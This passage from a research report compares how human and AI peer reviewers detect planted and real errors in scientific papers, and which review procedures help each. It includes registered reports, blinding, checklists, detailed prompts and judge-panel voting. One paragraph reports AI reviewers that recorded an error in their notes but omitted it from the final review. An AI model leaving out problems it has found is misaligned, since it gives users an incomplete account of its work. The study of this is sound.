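| Fang and colleagues, same errors | Qwen3.5-397B | Full review | Mention of the error | 27% |
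| Biswas and colleagues | Unnamed frontier model | Full review | Mention of the error | 63.9% |
| Xi and colleagues | GPT-5 | Up to ten passages | Error among them | 39.1% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 | List of comments | Matching comment | 71.6% |
| Litvak | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | List of comments | Matching comment | 71% |

Better models explain part of the difference. When Nguyen and colleagues gave each model the same single request, detection rates ranged from 14.7% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 59.8% for GPT-5.5. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) replaced the GPT model in an older review system with Claude Sonnet 4, and the system then detected considerably more planted contradictions, especially of a paper's main claims.

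But Qwen3.5-397B is also much newer than the models Dycke and Gurevych tested, and it still missed about four in five of their planted errors, so the kind of error must matter too. The Qwen systems mentioned only 9% or 10% of the damaged findings, such as correlations presented as causes, compared with 20% to 27% of the damaged conclusions. An overstated finding can read well and contradict no sentence or number in the paper, so a reviewer has to judge how much the evidence establishes. Overstatement is also a common way for real papers to be unsound.

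Other tests used errors that were easier to see. Teo and colleagues planted 1,164 contradictions in AI papers, and people who read a sample of 50 judged that 34% did not flow from the neighbouring sentences. Their system caught more than 70% of contradictions of a main claim, but a smaller share of contradictions of more minor points. An error counted as caught if any of four reviews mentioned it. In Biswas and colleagues' test, a single review request caught 61.1% of errors of correctness but 35.3% of errors in how a paper frames its problem and contribution.

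Asking a model to look for errors instead of reviewing the paper probably helps as well. *FLAWS* describes an early test by Liu and Shah (2023) in which GPT-4 did poorly when asked to review papers with planted errors and better when told to look for errors. Models in that test found the errors in 7 of 13 papers, according to the survey *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025).

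The request can't be the whole explanation, however, because ordinary reviews catch some errors quite well. Biswas and colleagues asked for full reviews, and a model given a single request, with no special stages, caught 42.9% of the errors they had planted. The gap between this and the 15% to 21% for the Qwen systems must come mostly from differences in the errors, the models, or both. Running GPT-5.5 or a newer model on Dycke and Gurevych's papers would show how much each contributes.

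Finally, detection rates measure how often a reviewer mentions an error, whereas Dycke and Gurevych measured whether errors changed the reviews' average tone, scores or number of comments about soundness. A reviewer could mention an error in a fifth of its reviews without changing these measures enough to show a difference. It might list the error ninth among twelve weaknesses and give the same score as before, or the comment might replace another one about soundness. Both would count as detections, although neither would stop the paper from being accepted.

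AI reviewers also find some errors that they then leave out of the final review. Fang and colleagues found cases in which their model had recorded the error in its log but didn't mention it in the review. In the AAAI-26 system, the stage that assessed a paper's significance caught 53.2% of the errors planted for it, while the final review mentioned only 44.8%. Someone who reads only the review can't tell whether the model missed an error or left it out, but a developer who keeps the model's notes can. Getting the model to report the errors it has already found may not require making it better at finding them.

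Even a reported error may not affect the decision. Of the human reviewers and organisers who answered a survey about the AAAI-26 reviews, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not. Many papers had no serious error to report, so 13.8% is not necessarily low. The 2026 detection rates measure how often a system names a known error. None of these studies reports how often a system concluded from the error that the paper's main claim failed, so the detection rates can't be read as correct rejection rates.

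### Errors that nobody planted

AI reviewers find a smaller share of the errors that led authors to withdraw real papers than of planted errors. Teo and colleagues ran their system on papers withdrawn from a preprint archive and compared its reviews with the authors' reasons for withdrawing them. The reviews included the authors' reason in 16% of cases, or 26% counting similar concerns. The same system had caught over 70% of planted contradictions of main claims.

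The drop is large, but natural errors may not be the only cause. Most of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and theoretical physics, while the system was designed for machine learning papers. Some of the authors' explanations were also too vague to match against the reviews. In one case, the authors wrote only that a certain lemma was flawed. The system had written that the paper did not convincingly establish that lemma, but the stricter count treated this as a miss.

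Newer models do better on real errors in equations and proofs. In Jayaram and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught just over half of them with a single request. A careful reader can verify such errors from the page, so we shouldn't expect models to catch flaws in experimental design at the same rate.

Many retractions have little to do with errors in the text. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) classified the reasons given in the notices for 12,651 retracted papers. It found that 27% of the notices cited errors or unreliable results, 22% cited a paper mill (a business that sells fabricated papers) or manipulated peer review, and 11% cited plagiarism. A reviewer may be unable to tell that a well-written manuscript came from a paper mill. So a model that fails to flag retracted papers isn't necessarily bad at judging whether conclusions follow from results.

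Audits of published papers don't depend on retractions. The checker that Bianchi and colleagues built on GPT-5 was usually right when it reported a mistake, and 54% of the mistakes it reported were in mathematics or formulas. It found one paper that gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when the true size was about 0.3 million. The checker had no search tool, so the correct figure must have come from its training. An AI reviewer can therefore sometimes catch a false statement that the paper gives no reason to doubt, at least when the subject is well known.

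The audit also offers some evidence on whether a model can tell serious mistakes from trivial ones. Of the 263 mistakes that experts confirmed, the experts rated 86 as potentially substantive and the checker rated 76 that way, with 62 in both groups. This is good agreement, but the bar was fairly low, because a mistake counted as substantive if it could confuse a typical reader, even if the paper's conclusion still held.

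The checker reported more mistakes in recent papers, with the NeurIPS average rising from 3.8 per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Papers have grown longer, but the increase remained when the researchers looked only at the first ten pages. They did not have experts test whether the checker was equally accurate on old and new papers, so some of the increase could come from differences in its accuracy.

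Simply asking a model whether a paper contains errors is nearly useless as a test of soundness. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) gave open-weight models the full text of articles from eight journals and asked whether the articles contained "clear errors". Gemma 3 27B answered yes for almost every article, and GPT-OSS 120B did so for over 90% of articles in six of the journals. Many of these answers may be true, given what Bianchi and colleagues found, but they don't distinguish sound papers from unsound ones.

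### How the results compare with human reviewers

None of these studies had people and models review the same damaged papers. The closest comparison is between Litvak's test and the migraine manuscript from the 1990s, since both used ten major or deliberately subtle errors per paper. Human reviewers reported about 34% of the migraine manuscript's major errors, and GPT-5.5 caught 71% of Litvak's. But the human reviewers were writing ordinary journal reviews and may have stopped listing faults early, while GPT-5.5 made far more comments than an editor would expect from a referee.

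Comparing full reviews is fairer, although the fields and errors still differ. Reviews from Biswas and colleagues' system mentioned 63.9% of the planted errors, and reviews from a single request to a model mentioned 42.9%. Human referees in the medical trials mentioned roughly a quarter to a third. Today's best AI reviewers very likely mention more planted errors than a typical human referee. The overstated findings in Dycke and Gurevych's test papers may be an exception, because Qwen3.5-397B caught so few of them that a human referee might do better, but nobody has tested human referees on those papers.

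Human and AI reviewers also raise different problems. Nguyen and colleagues compared human reviews of 70 conference papers with comments from three AI systems. Humans wrote 39% of the comments overall but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as comments on its novelty. The AI systems concentrated on technical details and particular claims. In the AAAI-26 survey, 46.6% of reviewers and organisers agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught.

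The strongest models tested by Nguyen and colleagues and by Litvak date from the first half of 2026, and later models may well find more errors. They are most likely to improve on errors that some current models already catch, because a single better model could match what a pool of models catches now. The omissions that all eleven of Litvak's systems missed are a harder test. A higher detection rate on contradictions and wrong signs would not show that a new model can detect what a paper leaves out.

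## Which review procedures helped human reviewers

Journals have tried to improve human reviewing by hiding a study's results or its authors' names, by adding statisticians or checklists, and by training reviewers. Several of these procedures change which papers get accepted or how well authors write them up. Hardly anyone has tested whether any of them leads reviewers to reject more unsound papers without also rejecting more sound ones.

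### Judging a study before anyone knows the results

Mahoney's referees could rate the same method higher or lower depending on its results only because they had seen the results. In a registered report, reviewers judge the study before there are any results. *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) describes the two stages of review. In the first, the authors submit their question, hypotheses, methods and planned analyses, and reviewers can ask for changes. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the study whatever it finds, as long as the authors follow the plan and interpret the results in line with the evidence. In the second, reviewers check whether the finished paper meets those two conditions, but they may not reconsider the quality of the method.

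If the tutoring report had used this format, reviewers would first have seen a plan to compare pupils' scores. They might have pointed out that the study had too few pupils to detect a gain of 2 points, while there was still time to recruit more. With publication guaranteed, the researchers would also have had less reason to present an interval from -1 to 5 as a success, and the second-stage reviewers ought to have objected if they did. But reviewers at both stages could have missed that the report misdescribed a review of earlier programmes, unless somebody opened that review.

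A journal can do something similar for finished studies through results-free review, which Mahoney had suggested: reviewers first see the manuscript without its results and discussion. This is quicker for authors because they don't have to wait for approval before starting the study. However, reviewers can no longer improve the design, and authors who tried five analyses can still describe only the one that worked.

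In both formats, the first decision can't depend on the result, and no trial is needed to show that. Evidence is needed on whether the decisions are better, and whether reviewers' feelings about the result influence them at the second stage, when they judge whether the result supports the conclusion.

### More null results and higher ratings

According to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025), over 300 journals offer registered reports, up from a handful in 2013. Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

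The 96% success rate is hard to believe as a record of what psychologists find. Even if every hypothesis were true and every study had a 90% chance of detecting the effect, only 90% of studies would succeed. So ordinary papers must leave out or rework some failures.

It is less clear how much of the gap registered reports closed by preventing this. Suppose that ordinary studies also succeed 44% of the time. For 96% of published studies to be successes, journals would have to publish all 44 successes from every 100 studies and only about 2 of the 56 failures. In the publicly funded American experiments mentioned earlier, researchers never wrote up about two thirds of their null results, but losing that many would raise the share of successes only from 44% to 70%. The rest could come from journals rejecting null results and authors reanalyzing their data to get a success, or from a difference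 in the hypotheses. Chambers and Tzavella point out that authors may use registered reports to test riskier ideas because they know the journal will publish the result either way, and that the format may attract authors who were already careful.

Reviewers also rate registered reports more highly than ordinary papers. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) describes a study led by Courtney Soderberg and Tim Errington, in which 353 researchers each reviewed one of 29 registered reports and a matched ordinary paper from a set of 57. They read and rated the introduction and methods before seeing any results, so the findings were less likely to influence those ratings.

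On average, registered reports scored higher on all 19 criteria. The differences were large for overall quality and for the rigour of the methods and analysis, but slight for novelty. The pattern held among reviewers who had said they were sceptical or neutral about the format.

The biggest doubt about both comparisons is that authors choose the format. Soderberg and Errington partly addressed this by taking half of the comparison papers from the same lead authors, but an author may still save the best-planned study for a registered report. The Center for Open Science also promotes the format, although its own researchers say the study was observational. The ratings measure reviewers' opinions of rigour, not whether the conclusions were right.

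One comparison does concern whether results are correct. Chambers and Tzavella describe an attempt to recompute the results of 35 registered reports in psychology from their original data and code. It succeeded for 57% of them, compared with 31% of ordinary papers in an earlier analysis. The remaining 43% of the registered reports contained numbers that others could not reproduce from the same data, even though they had passed two stages of review, neither of which requires reviewers to rerun the analysis.

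### Small pilots and a missing trial

The evidence on results-free review is thinner. BMC Psychology ran an opt-in trial of it from 2016 to 2020, then returned to its usual procedure. Early in the trial, Button, Clark and colleagues reported in *Feasibility of a Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Results-Blind Peer Review* that 14 of 50 papers (28%) had entered. Only six of those had received a first decision, in an average of 46 days, compared with 82 for the journal as a whole.

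The pilot had no control group because it was meant to test whether a randomised trial was practical. The low uptake shows why randomising matters. Authors with null results have the most to gain from hiding them from reviewers at first, so papers entered voluntarily would probably report null results more often than other papers, even if the procedure had no effect on reviewers.

*Comparative Political Studies* went further and devoted a special issue to manuscripts that did not mention their results. Findley, Jensen and colleagues (2016), in *Can Results-Free Review Reduce Publication Bias?*, report that the issue received 19 submissions and published three. According to Marginal Revolution's *Results Free Review* (2016), referees gave close attention to each paper's theory and design. This is the hoped-for result, but there were no ordinary reviews of the same manuscripts for comparison.

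The *European Journal of Parapsychology* also published an early form of registered report, alongside ordinary papers, for 17 years from the mid-1970s. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot compared the two kinds of paper in *Registered reports* (2019) and concluded that the format had probably reduced questionable research practices, though they call their evidence circumstantial. The format suits this field because, as Koehler's experiment shows, parapsychologists and sceptics can agree on a method more easily when neither side knows whose view the result will support.

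Nobody seems to have run a proper randomised trial of registered reports. HigherGov's *Randomized Control Trial of the Registered Reports Publishing Format* lists an American government grant for one, but the grant now supports a more modest experiment, described in the Center for Open Science's *The Registered Revisions Project*. When reviewers ask for new data or analyses, some randomly chosen authors submit a plan for the extra work, and the journal accepts the paper in principle before they carry it out. By the end of May 2025, a pilot at seven journals had randomised 24 manuscripts and reached a final decision on five.

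The researchers will mainly measure how long the decision takes. They will also count null results, but they don't plan to check whether the accepted papers' conclusions are correct. *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (June 2026), a survey of the research in psychology, described the evidence as limited.

### Hiding the authors' names

Hiding authors' names is much easier to randomise, since an editor can send the same manuscript with and without them. Kanu Okike and colleagues did this in the orthopaedic trial mentioned earlier, whose invented paper carried the names of two eminent surgeons. Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016) reports that 87% of the reviewers who saw the names recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who did not. With 62 reviewers in one group and 57 in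 the other, the true gap could plausibly be from about 4 to 33 percentage points.

Reviewers who saw the authors' names also rated the same methods higher than blinded reviewers did. Okike told Retraction Watch that such differences were around 1 point on a ten-point scale and were statistically significant in seven of the eight categories (*Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors' identities*, 2016).

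The manuscript contained five subtle errors, and both groups found fewer than one on average. So hiding the names made reviewers demand more before accepting the paper, but there is no sign that it made them better at finding its errors. In the terms used earlier, the criterion rose, but the trial can't show whether discriminability changed because it had no error-free version of the paper.

The trial also had no version that named little-known authors, so it can't separate the effect of fame from the effect of seeing any name at all, as a reader pointed out below the interview. This journal lets authors choose whether to hide their names, so some reviewers may have assumed that anonymous authors weren't famous.

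In Godlee's trial at the *BMJ*, hiding authors' names seemed to make reviewers less likely to reject a bad paper, the opposite of what Okike found. Both results could be right, because hiding names removes whatever advantage or disadvantage they give, and that depends on whose names they are. An editor can't expect hiding names to make reviewers stricter in general.

Across pooled trials, hiding authors' names from reviewers makes little difference to review quality. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) estimates an improvement of 0.12 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from -0.12 to 0.36. Its estimate of the effect on recommending rejection is even less certain, since the interval runs from less than half to one and a half times the odds when names are shown. An early trial, *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* (1990), was more encouraging.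 Reviews of anonymous manuscripts averaged 3.5 on a five-point quality scale, compared with 3.1 for other reviews.

The evidence that hiding authors' names makes review fairer is stronger. Uchida (2025) sent each of the 657 papers submitted to an academic conference to two reviewers who knew the authors' names and two who did not. Hiding the names significantly reduced the gaps in scores and acceptances between students and more senior authors, and between authors from higher- and lower-ranked institutions, but had no significant effect on differences by gender. Lab Manager, a trade magazine, reports that in a trial led by Charles Fox, a former executive editor of *Functional Ecology*, hiding names reduced the advantage of authors from richer and English-speaking countries.

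Uchida also followed the papers for five years. Judging by citations and later publication, the papers that the blind reviewers chose were about as good as those that the others chose. This is reassuring for anyone who feared that hiding names would throw away useful information, but it also suggests that reviewers without the names were no better at picking good work. (Citations are a poor guide to whether a conclusion is right, so a difference in soundness could have gone unnoticed.)

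Hiding names also often fails to conceal identity. In the 1990 trial, it worked for 73% of reviewers. *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers*, a study of 1,200 applications for American medical research grants, found that redaction made it harder, but far from impossible, for reviewers to guess features of the applicant's identity.

### Adding a statistician

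A referee who knows the subject may still not know the statistics, so some journals add a specialist. Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, tested this at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish medical journal. They randomly divided 129 manuscripts into four groups. All had two clinical reviewers. One group also got a statistical reviewer, in another the reviewers received a letter suggesting reporting guidelines, a third had both, and the fourth had neither. (Reporting guidelines list the information that a paper should contain, such as how the researchers randomised the patients.)

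Two evaluators then scored each paper before and after review on a scale from 36 to 180. Papers improved by about 10 points with a statistician and 4.6 without one, a difference of 5.5. Suggesting guidelines added only 0.9 points, which could easily be chance. The published 95% interval for the statistician's effect, 4.3 to 6.7, seems too narrow. Given the reported spread in the improvements and the number of papers, it should be roughly 3.2 to 7.8, which still excludes zero.

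The improvement from adding a statistician is small, about 4% of the scale's range. It is unclear how much of it came from statistical expertise, because the papers with a statistician had three reviewers instead of two, and a third clinician might also have helped.

For catching wrong conclusions, the scores on individual items matter more than the total score. The statistician significantly improved 10 of the 36 items on the scale, including the quantitative methods, the study design and the clarity of reporting. None of the five items about the discussion section improved significantly. These items cover the strength and tone of the argument, the limitations of the study and how far the authors generalised. With 115 papers left in the analysis, the trial could have missed a modest improvement in them, but it gives no evidence that a statistician stops authors from claiming more than their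 results support.

Cobo, Cortés and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review*, then tried a more forceful use of the guidelines at the same journal. A senior statistician checked each paper against the guidelines and wrote to its authors about whatever was missing, instead of the guidelines being suggested to reviewers. This took over an hour per paper and produced an average of 13.5 suggestions.

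Overall quality improved in 43% of the papers that got this extra review and in 20% of the others. On the main outcome, the size of that improvement, the extra review added 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but the interval ran from -0.05 to 0.54 and the researchers had hoped for 0.40. Authors were also less willing to follow these suggestions than those from ordinary reviews. Some of the requests probably came too late, since authors can't report a sample-size calculation they never made.

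Before the trial began, the editors had turned down 34 of the 126 papers and judged the other 92 suitable for publication. So the trial measured how much an extra review improved papers the journal already wanted, and it provides very little evidence about whether such a review would help to reject a bad one. The scale was also designed to assess the written report rather than the research behind it, so a paper can score well by describing a biased method clearly.

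### Questions that the reviewer has to answer

In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (2019), Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues had 119 beginners check manuscripts with a structured tool. Most were doctors, and none had ever reviewed a report of a randomised trial. After some online training, each had up to 30 minutes to check one manuscript for nine problems. Eight concerned missing information. For the ninth, the beginner looked up the trial's public registration and checked whether the main outcome registered there matched the one in the paper.

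That last check can help catch wrong conclusions. Suppose the researchers in the tutoring study had registered reading scores as their main outcome, found no gain, and then presented an improvement in mathematics as if that had been their aim. Someone who read only the paper would see nothing wrong. The more outcomes the researchers could choose from, the more likely it is that one improved by luck.

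Chauvin and colleagues compared the beginners' answers with the journals' own reviewers' comments on the same manuscripts. Pairs of experts decided which problems the manuscripts actually had.

| | Beginners with the tool | Journals' reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| All nine problems: real ones reported | 352 of 421 (84%) | 80 of 421 (19%) |
| All nine problems: false alarms | 241 of 650 (37%) | 131 of 650 (20%) |
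| Switched main outcomes reported | 22 of 36 (61%) | 4 of 36 (11%) |
| Switched main outcomes: false alarms | 19 of 83 (23%) | 2 of 83 (2%) |

The beginners raised far more false alarms, so part of their success came from reporting problems more often. But they could also tell good reporting from bad. Applying the earlier formula to the first two rows gives a d' of about 1.3 for the beginners and almost exactly zero for the journals' reviewers, who were as likely to ask for information the experts considered adequately reported as for information that was missing. The beginners classified an average of 6.39 of the nine items correctly, and the journals' reviewers 5.03. Someone who never reported a problem would have scored 5.46.

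The comparison shows that reviewers leave these checks undone when nobody asks for them, and that inexperienced people can do many of them in half an hour. It doesn't show that experienced reviewers are less capable. The journals' reviewers had the whole paper to assess and hadn't been asked to check these nine things, while the beginners had one narrow task and knew they were in a study. The comparison also wasn't randomised.

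The tool worked best on questions with a clear answer. The beginners correctly judged 89% of the papers with inadequate trial registration details and 95% of those with adequate ones. But they reported a problem with how almost every paper described side effects, including 44 of the 48 that the experts thought were fine. The tool counted an item as incomplete if a single detail was missing, whereas the experts objected only if the gap would seriously hinder someone using the study. A checklist may not be able to teach beginners which omissions matter.

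The advantage is harder to interpret for switched outcomes. The beginners caught 18 more of them than the journals' reviewers did, but also raised 17 more false alarms. An editor would probably accept the extra false alarms, since looking up a registration again takes only a few minutes. But the journals' reviewers reported so few switches, correctly or incorrectly, that we can't tell whether the tool made the beginners better at recognising switches or just prompted them to look.

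### Training and reminders

The gains from training are smaller. A Cochrane review, which searched up to April 2022, pooled ten randomised trials, covering 722 reviewers in some and 491 manuscripts in others. Only one trial, with 418 reviewers, measured error detection. Trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7, a difference of 0.55 (95% interval 0.20 to 0.90). Training would therefore raise a reviewer's chance of catching a single decisive error from 30% to 36%, if that error were about as easy to find as these nine.

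Cochrane has low confidence in this modest benefit. The averages closely match those for the third paper in Schroter's trial at the *BMJ*, so both probably come from the same trial. The difference in Schroter's trial was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for the groups' starting scores, so the lasting benefit may be smaller than Cochrane's estimate.

Training reviewers had little or no effect on the overall ratings of their reviews. Cochrane could not tell whether a video course made reviewers agree with one another more, because the only trial had 75 participants.

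Cochrane is more confident about reminders, which it finds probably do little or nothing. In two trials with 421 manuscripts, journals emailed reviewers to remind them to check the items on reporting checklists. The share of items that the papers reported adequately rose by 2 percentage points, with an interval from -2 to 6.

This fits with the failure of the guidelines that Cobo and colleagues suggested to reviewers in their first trial. Reviewers did not have to return the checklist or say whether they had used it, so the researchers couldn't tell if anyone had. Chauvin and colleagues' beginners had to answer every question before the tool produced a report. That requirement could explain why a checklist helped so much in their study and so little in the others, although the beginners also had training and no other task.

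### Ranking the procedures

The table ranks the procedures by how strong the evidence is that they improve anything. A high place doesn't mean a large benefit.

| | Procedure | Best evidence | What improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hiding authors' names | Randomised trials at journals and a conference | Fairness to less prestigious authors |
| 2 | Adding a statistician | Randomised, at one journal | Reporting |
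| 3 | Training | One randomised trial with planted errors | Error detection, slightly |
| 4 | Structured tool | Same manuscripts, but not randomised | Detection of missing information and switched outcomes |
| 5 | Registered reports | Matched papers whose authors chose the format | Share of null results, ratings for rigour |
| 6 | Extra review against guidelines | Randomised, but uncertain on the main outcome | Reporting, possibly |
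| 7 | Results-free review | Pilots without a control group | Not known |
| 8 | Reminders and suggested checklists | Randomised trials | Little or nothing |

Nobody has shown that any of these procedures makes reviewers better at rejecting papers with wrong conclusions while still accepting sound ones. Training, the structured tool and registered reports come closest. Training has the best evidence, because the trial was randomised and used planted errors. But every paper in the trial deserved rejection, so the trained reviewers may just have become stricter. The structured tool exposed switched outcomes, which often make a conclusion unreliable, but its users didn't judge the conclusions. Registered reports prevent reviewers from favouring a welcome result and give authors much less reason to manufacture one, but researchers have not tested how well second-stage reviewers spot a conclusion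 that the results don't support.

The evidence for the other procedures concerns reporting or fairness. Hiding the authors' names ranks first in the table, but reviewers who didn't know the names found no more errors in either of the trials that counted planted ones. If a study has not begun, an editor worried about welcome but wrong conclusions would do better to use a registered report, despite its lower rank. Most papers arrive with their results already in. For those, the most promising step is to have someone compare the paper with its registration and answer specific questions about what they find.

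## Which review procedures help AI reviewers

Human reviewers caught more problems when a tool made them answer specific questions than when a journal reminded them of a checklist. AI reviewers seem to be similar. The best-supported procedures tell the model exactly what to check and make some of those checks mandatory. Having several judges vote helps much less, and nobody seems to have properly tested hiding a study's results from an AI reviewer.

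### Detailed instructions and compulsory checks

Zubeldia and colleagues ran the most complete comparison. They took 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and made three damaged copies of each. Each copy normally contained four errors: a misreported source, a numerical inconsistency, a mathematical mistake and a general problem such as a contradiction between the abstract and the body. Each type of error was subtle in one copy, clear in another and blatant in the third. One paper had too few equations for the mathematical mistakes, so there were 357 errors in total.

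Twelve systems reviewed the papers. Six paired a single model (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro) with either the one-sentence request for a referee report or the 978-line prompt. Two used the same prompts with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which could run programs and download papers. Three were publicly available review tools, one of which reviewed only the astrophysics papers. The last was Skepthical, the researchers' own system, which checks the general argument, the mathematics, the numbers and the citations separately. Its citation check has to download the cited papers and compare them with what the authors say about them.

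In the table, the first figure in each cell is for astrophysics and the second for machine learning. The last column shows how often a system's objections to the undamaged papers were clearly false.

| System | All errors found | Citation errors found | False objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% / 76.7% | 46.7% / 53.3% | 2.8% / 4.0% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 61.3% / 81.1% | 18.2% / 57.8% | 3.4% / 13.0% |
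| Claude Code, detailed prompt | 61.0% / 73.3% | 26.7% / 60.0% | 3.5% / 6.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed prompt | 53.3% / 72.2% | 20.9% / 57.8% | 5.2% / 11.5% |
| Claude Code, one-sentence prompt | 28.8% / 34.4% | 8.9% / 15.6% | 7.4% / 7.4% |

The detailed prompt alone raised Claude Code's detection rate by 32 percentage points on astrophysics papers and 39 on machine learning papers. With the one-sentence prompt, the agent only read each astrophysics paper and replied, and it found fewer errors than a single request to the same model. With the detailed prompt and the same tools, it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts and caught 91.1% of the numerical errors, more than any other system.

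The prompt also named the kinds of error the researchers had planted. A 471-word version that did little more than list them, with examples, produced most of Claude Code's gain (24 of the 32 points and 32 of the 39). The list suits almost any empirical paper, so a developer could use it without knowing what is wrong with a particular one. But the gain may be smaller for problems the prompt doesn't mention.

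More detailed instructions partly made up for a weaker model. With the one-sentence prompt, detection rates on astrophysics papers ranged from 11.9% for Gemini to 60.5% for GPT-5.5. The detailed prompt raised Gemini's rate to 37.3% and left GPT-5.5's almost unchanged.

AI reviewers can miss citation errors when they are allowed to check the cited papers but not required to. Skepthical, which requires the check, caught 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics papers, while none of the other eleven systems caught more than 26.7%. Claude Code could also have downloaded the cited papers, and its detailed prompt included Skepthical's instructions for checking them, but the logs show that it never did.

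Forced retrieval gave no such lead on machine learning papers, where Claude Code caught 60.0% of the citation errors and Skepthical 53.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anyone who knew the field could have recognised 14 of the 45 machine learning errors, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics. The models also seem to have had better knowledge of the machine learning literature. With the detailed prompt, the three single models found 17% of citation errors in astrophysics and 47% in machine learning, and the machine learning figure would still have been about 40% if the mix of errors had been the same as in astrophysics. Opening the source therefore matters most when the model hasn't already learned what it contains.

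Retrieval probably explains only part of Skepthical's lead. The system also combines models from three companies, and its citation check found only 11 of the 21 citation errors mentioned in its astrophysics reviews. The other ten appeared only in other parts of the reviews. The citation check usually missed an error because it had never selected the claim. It examines one claim for every ten thousand characters, up to ten, plus up to three more that look suspicious.

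The systems often missed even blatant citation errors, like the one in the tutoring report. On average, the ten systems with a meaningful detection rate caught 24% of them in astrophysics, and the nine such systems tested on machine learning caught 52%.

### False alarms

False alarms were fairly rare. Two small open-weight review models were exceptions, but they also found almost none of the planted errors. For every other system, fewer than 9% of objections to the undamaged astrophysics papers were clearly false. On the undamaged machine learning papers, the rate was below 10% for most systems and between 11.5% and 22.7% for the three single models with the detailed prompt. Skepthical raised about seven objections per undamaged paper. Only three of its 106 objections in astrophysics and four of its 99 in machine learning were clearly false. The others identified real problems or were too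 ambiguous to classify.

Objections to the mathematics were much less reliable. For the stronger systems combined, 30% of mathematical objections were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of objections about general issues. Mathematical objections accounted for half of all false alarms. An editor should therefore have someone rework an equation before acting on an AI reviewer's claim that it is wrong.

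Skepthical's rate may be inflated. The researchers checked every system's mathematical objections with Skepthical's mathematics module, so objections that came from that module were more likely to pass.

In astrophysics, the long prompt's main advantage over the short one was fewer false objections. With the short, 471-word prompt, 17% to 27% of the single models' objections were false, compared with 3% to 6% with the long prompt. In machine learning, both prompts produced false objections at similar rates.

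Zubeldia and colleagues counted wrong objections and didn't ask for verdicts, so these percentages are not false rejection rates. Their results show that detailed instructions and compulsory checks help AI reviewers find errors, but not whether these procedures make the final decision more accurate.

### Checking the tutoring report

The model can apply the same kind of procedure to the tutoring report. It first extracts the two claims that the conclusion depends on, which are that scores rose by 2 points, with an interval from -1 to 5, and that an earlier review found that tutoring works. Working backwards from the conclusion is probably safer than picking out whatever looks important, since Skepthical's citation check failed mostly by not selecting the right claims.

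Next, the model opens the cited review, finds the passage that reports the overall result and compares it with the sentence in the tutoring report. The report cites the review as support for tutoring, but the review found no effect, so the model records the claim as contradicted. (Skepthical's other possible verdicts are supported, weakly supported, partially supported and unrelated.) Skepthical instructs the checking model to rely only on the cited source, which should limit the influence of the model's prior beliefs about tutoring. If the source is unavailable, the model should record the claim as unchecked rather than assume it is right.

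A program then recomputes the interval. Suppose the table gives 192 pupils in each group and a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error of the difference is 15 × √(1/192 + 1/192), or 1.53 points. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of 3 points, so the interval does run from -1 to 5. The arithmetic is right and only the conclusion is wrong. If the report had instead given an interval from 1 to 3, it would have looked convincing, but the calculation would have shown that 192 pupils per group were far too few to produce such a narrow interval.

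The model waits until this point to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Here it does not, because the interval includes zero and the source contradicts the paper's account of it. This step needs its own instruction because a reviewer could otherwise add these two findings to a list of ten minor comments without giving a verdict. The judgment can also be wrong even when every check is correct. Brown and colleagues' judges, for example, often confirmed the facts and then deferred to a false note.

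The final judge should probably have both the record of these checks and the full report. Giving it only the record would prevent the report's fluent prose from influencing it, but a similar approach made judging worse when *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (2026) tested it on comparisons between two answers. One request extracted the evidence, and another chose the better answer from this record without seeing the original question or answers. An extract can leave out something important, and a judge that sees only the extract can't notice the omission.

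### Why a panel's vote adds so little

If three judges were each right 80% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right 89.6% of the time. Real AI judges tend to make mistakes on the same items, so voting improves accuracy much less.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured this in July 2026. Their calculation gives each item its own probability q that a judge gets it right. Some items are easy, with q near 1, and others mislead almost every judge, with q near 0. The values of q follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, whose shape depends on the judges' average accuracy p and the correlation ρ between their errors:

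α = p(1/ρ - 1)

β = (1 - p)(1/ρ - 1)

For an item with a given q, the majority of three votes is correct with probability 3q²(1 - q) + q³. Averaging this over the beta distribution gives the panel's accuracy. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.7, that accuracy is 80.5%, so two extra judges add half a percentage point, compared with nearly ten if the judges' errors were independent.

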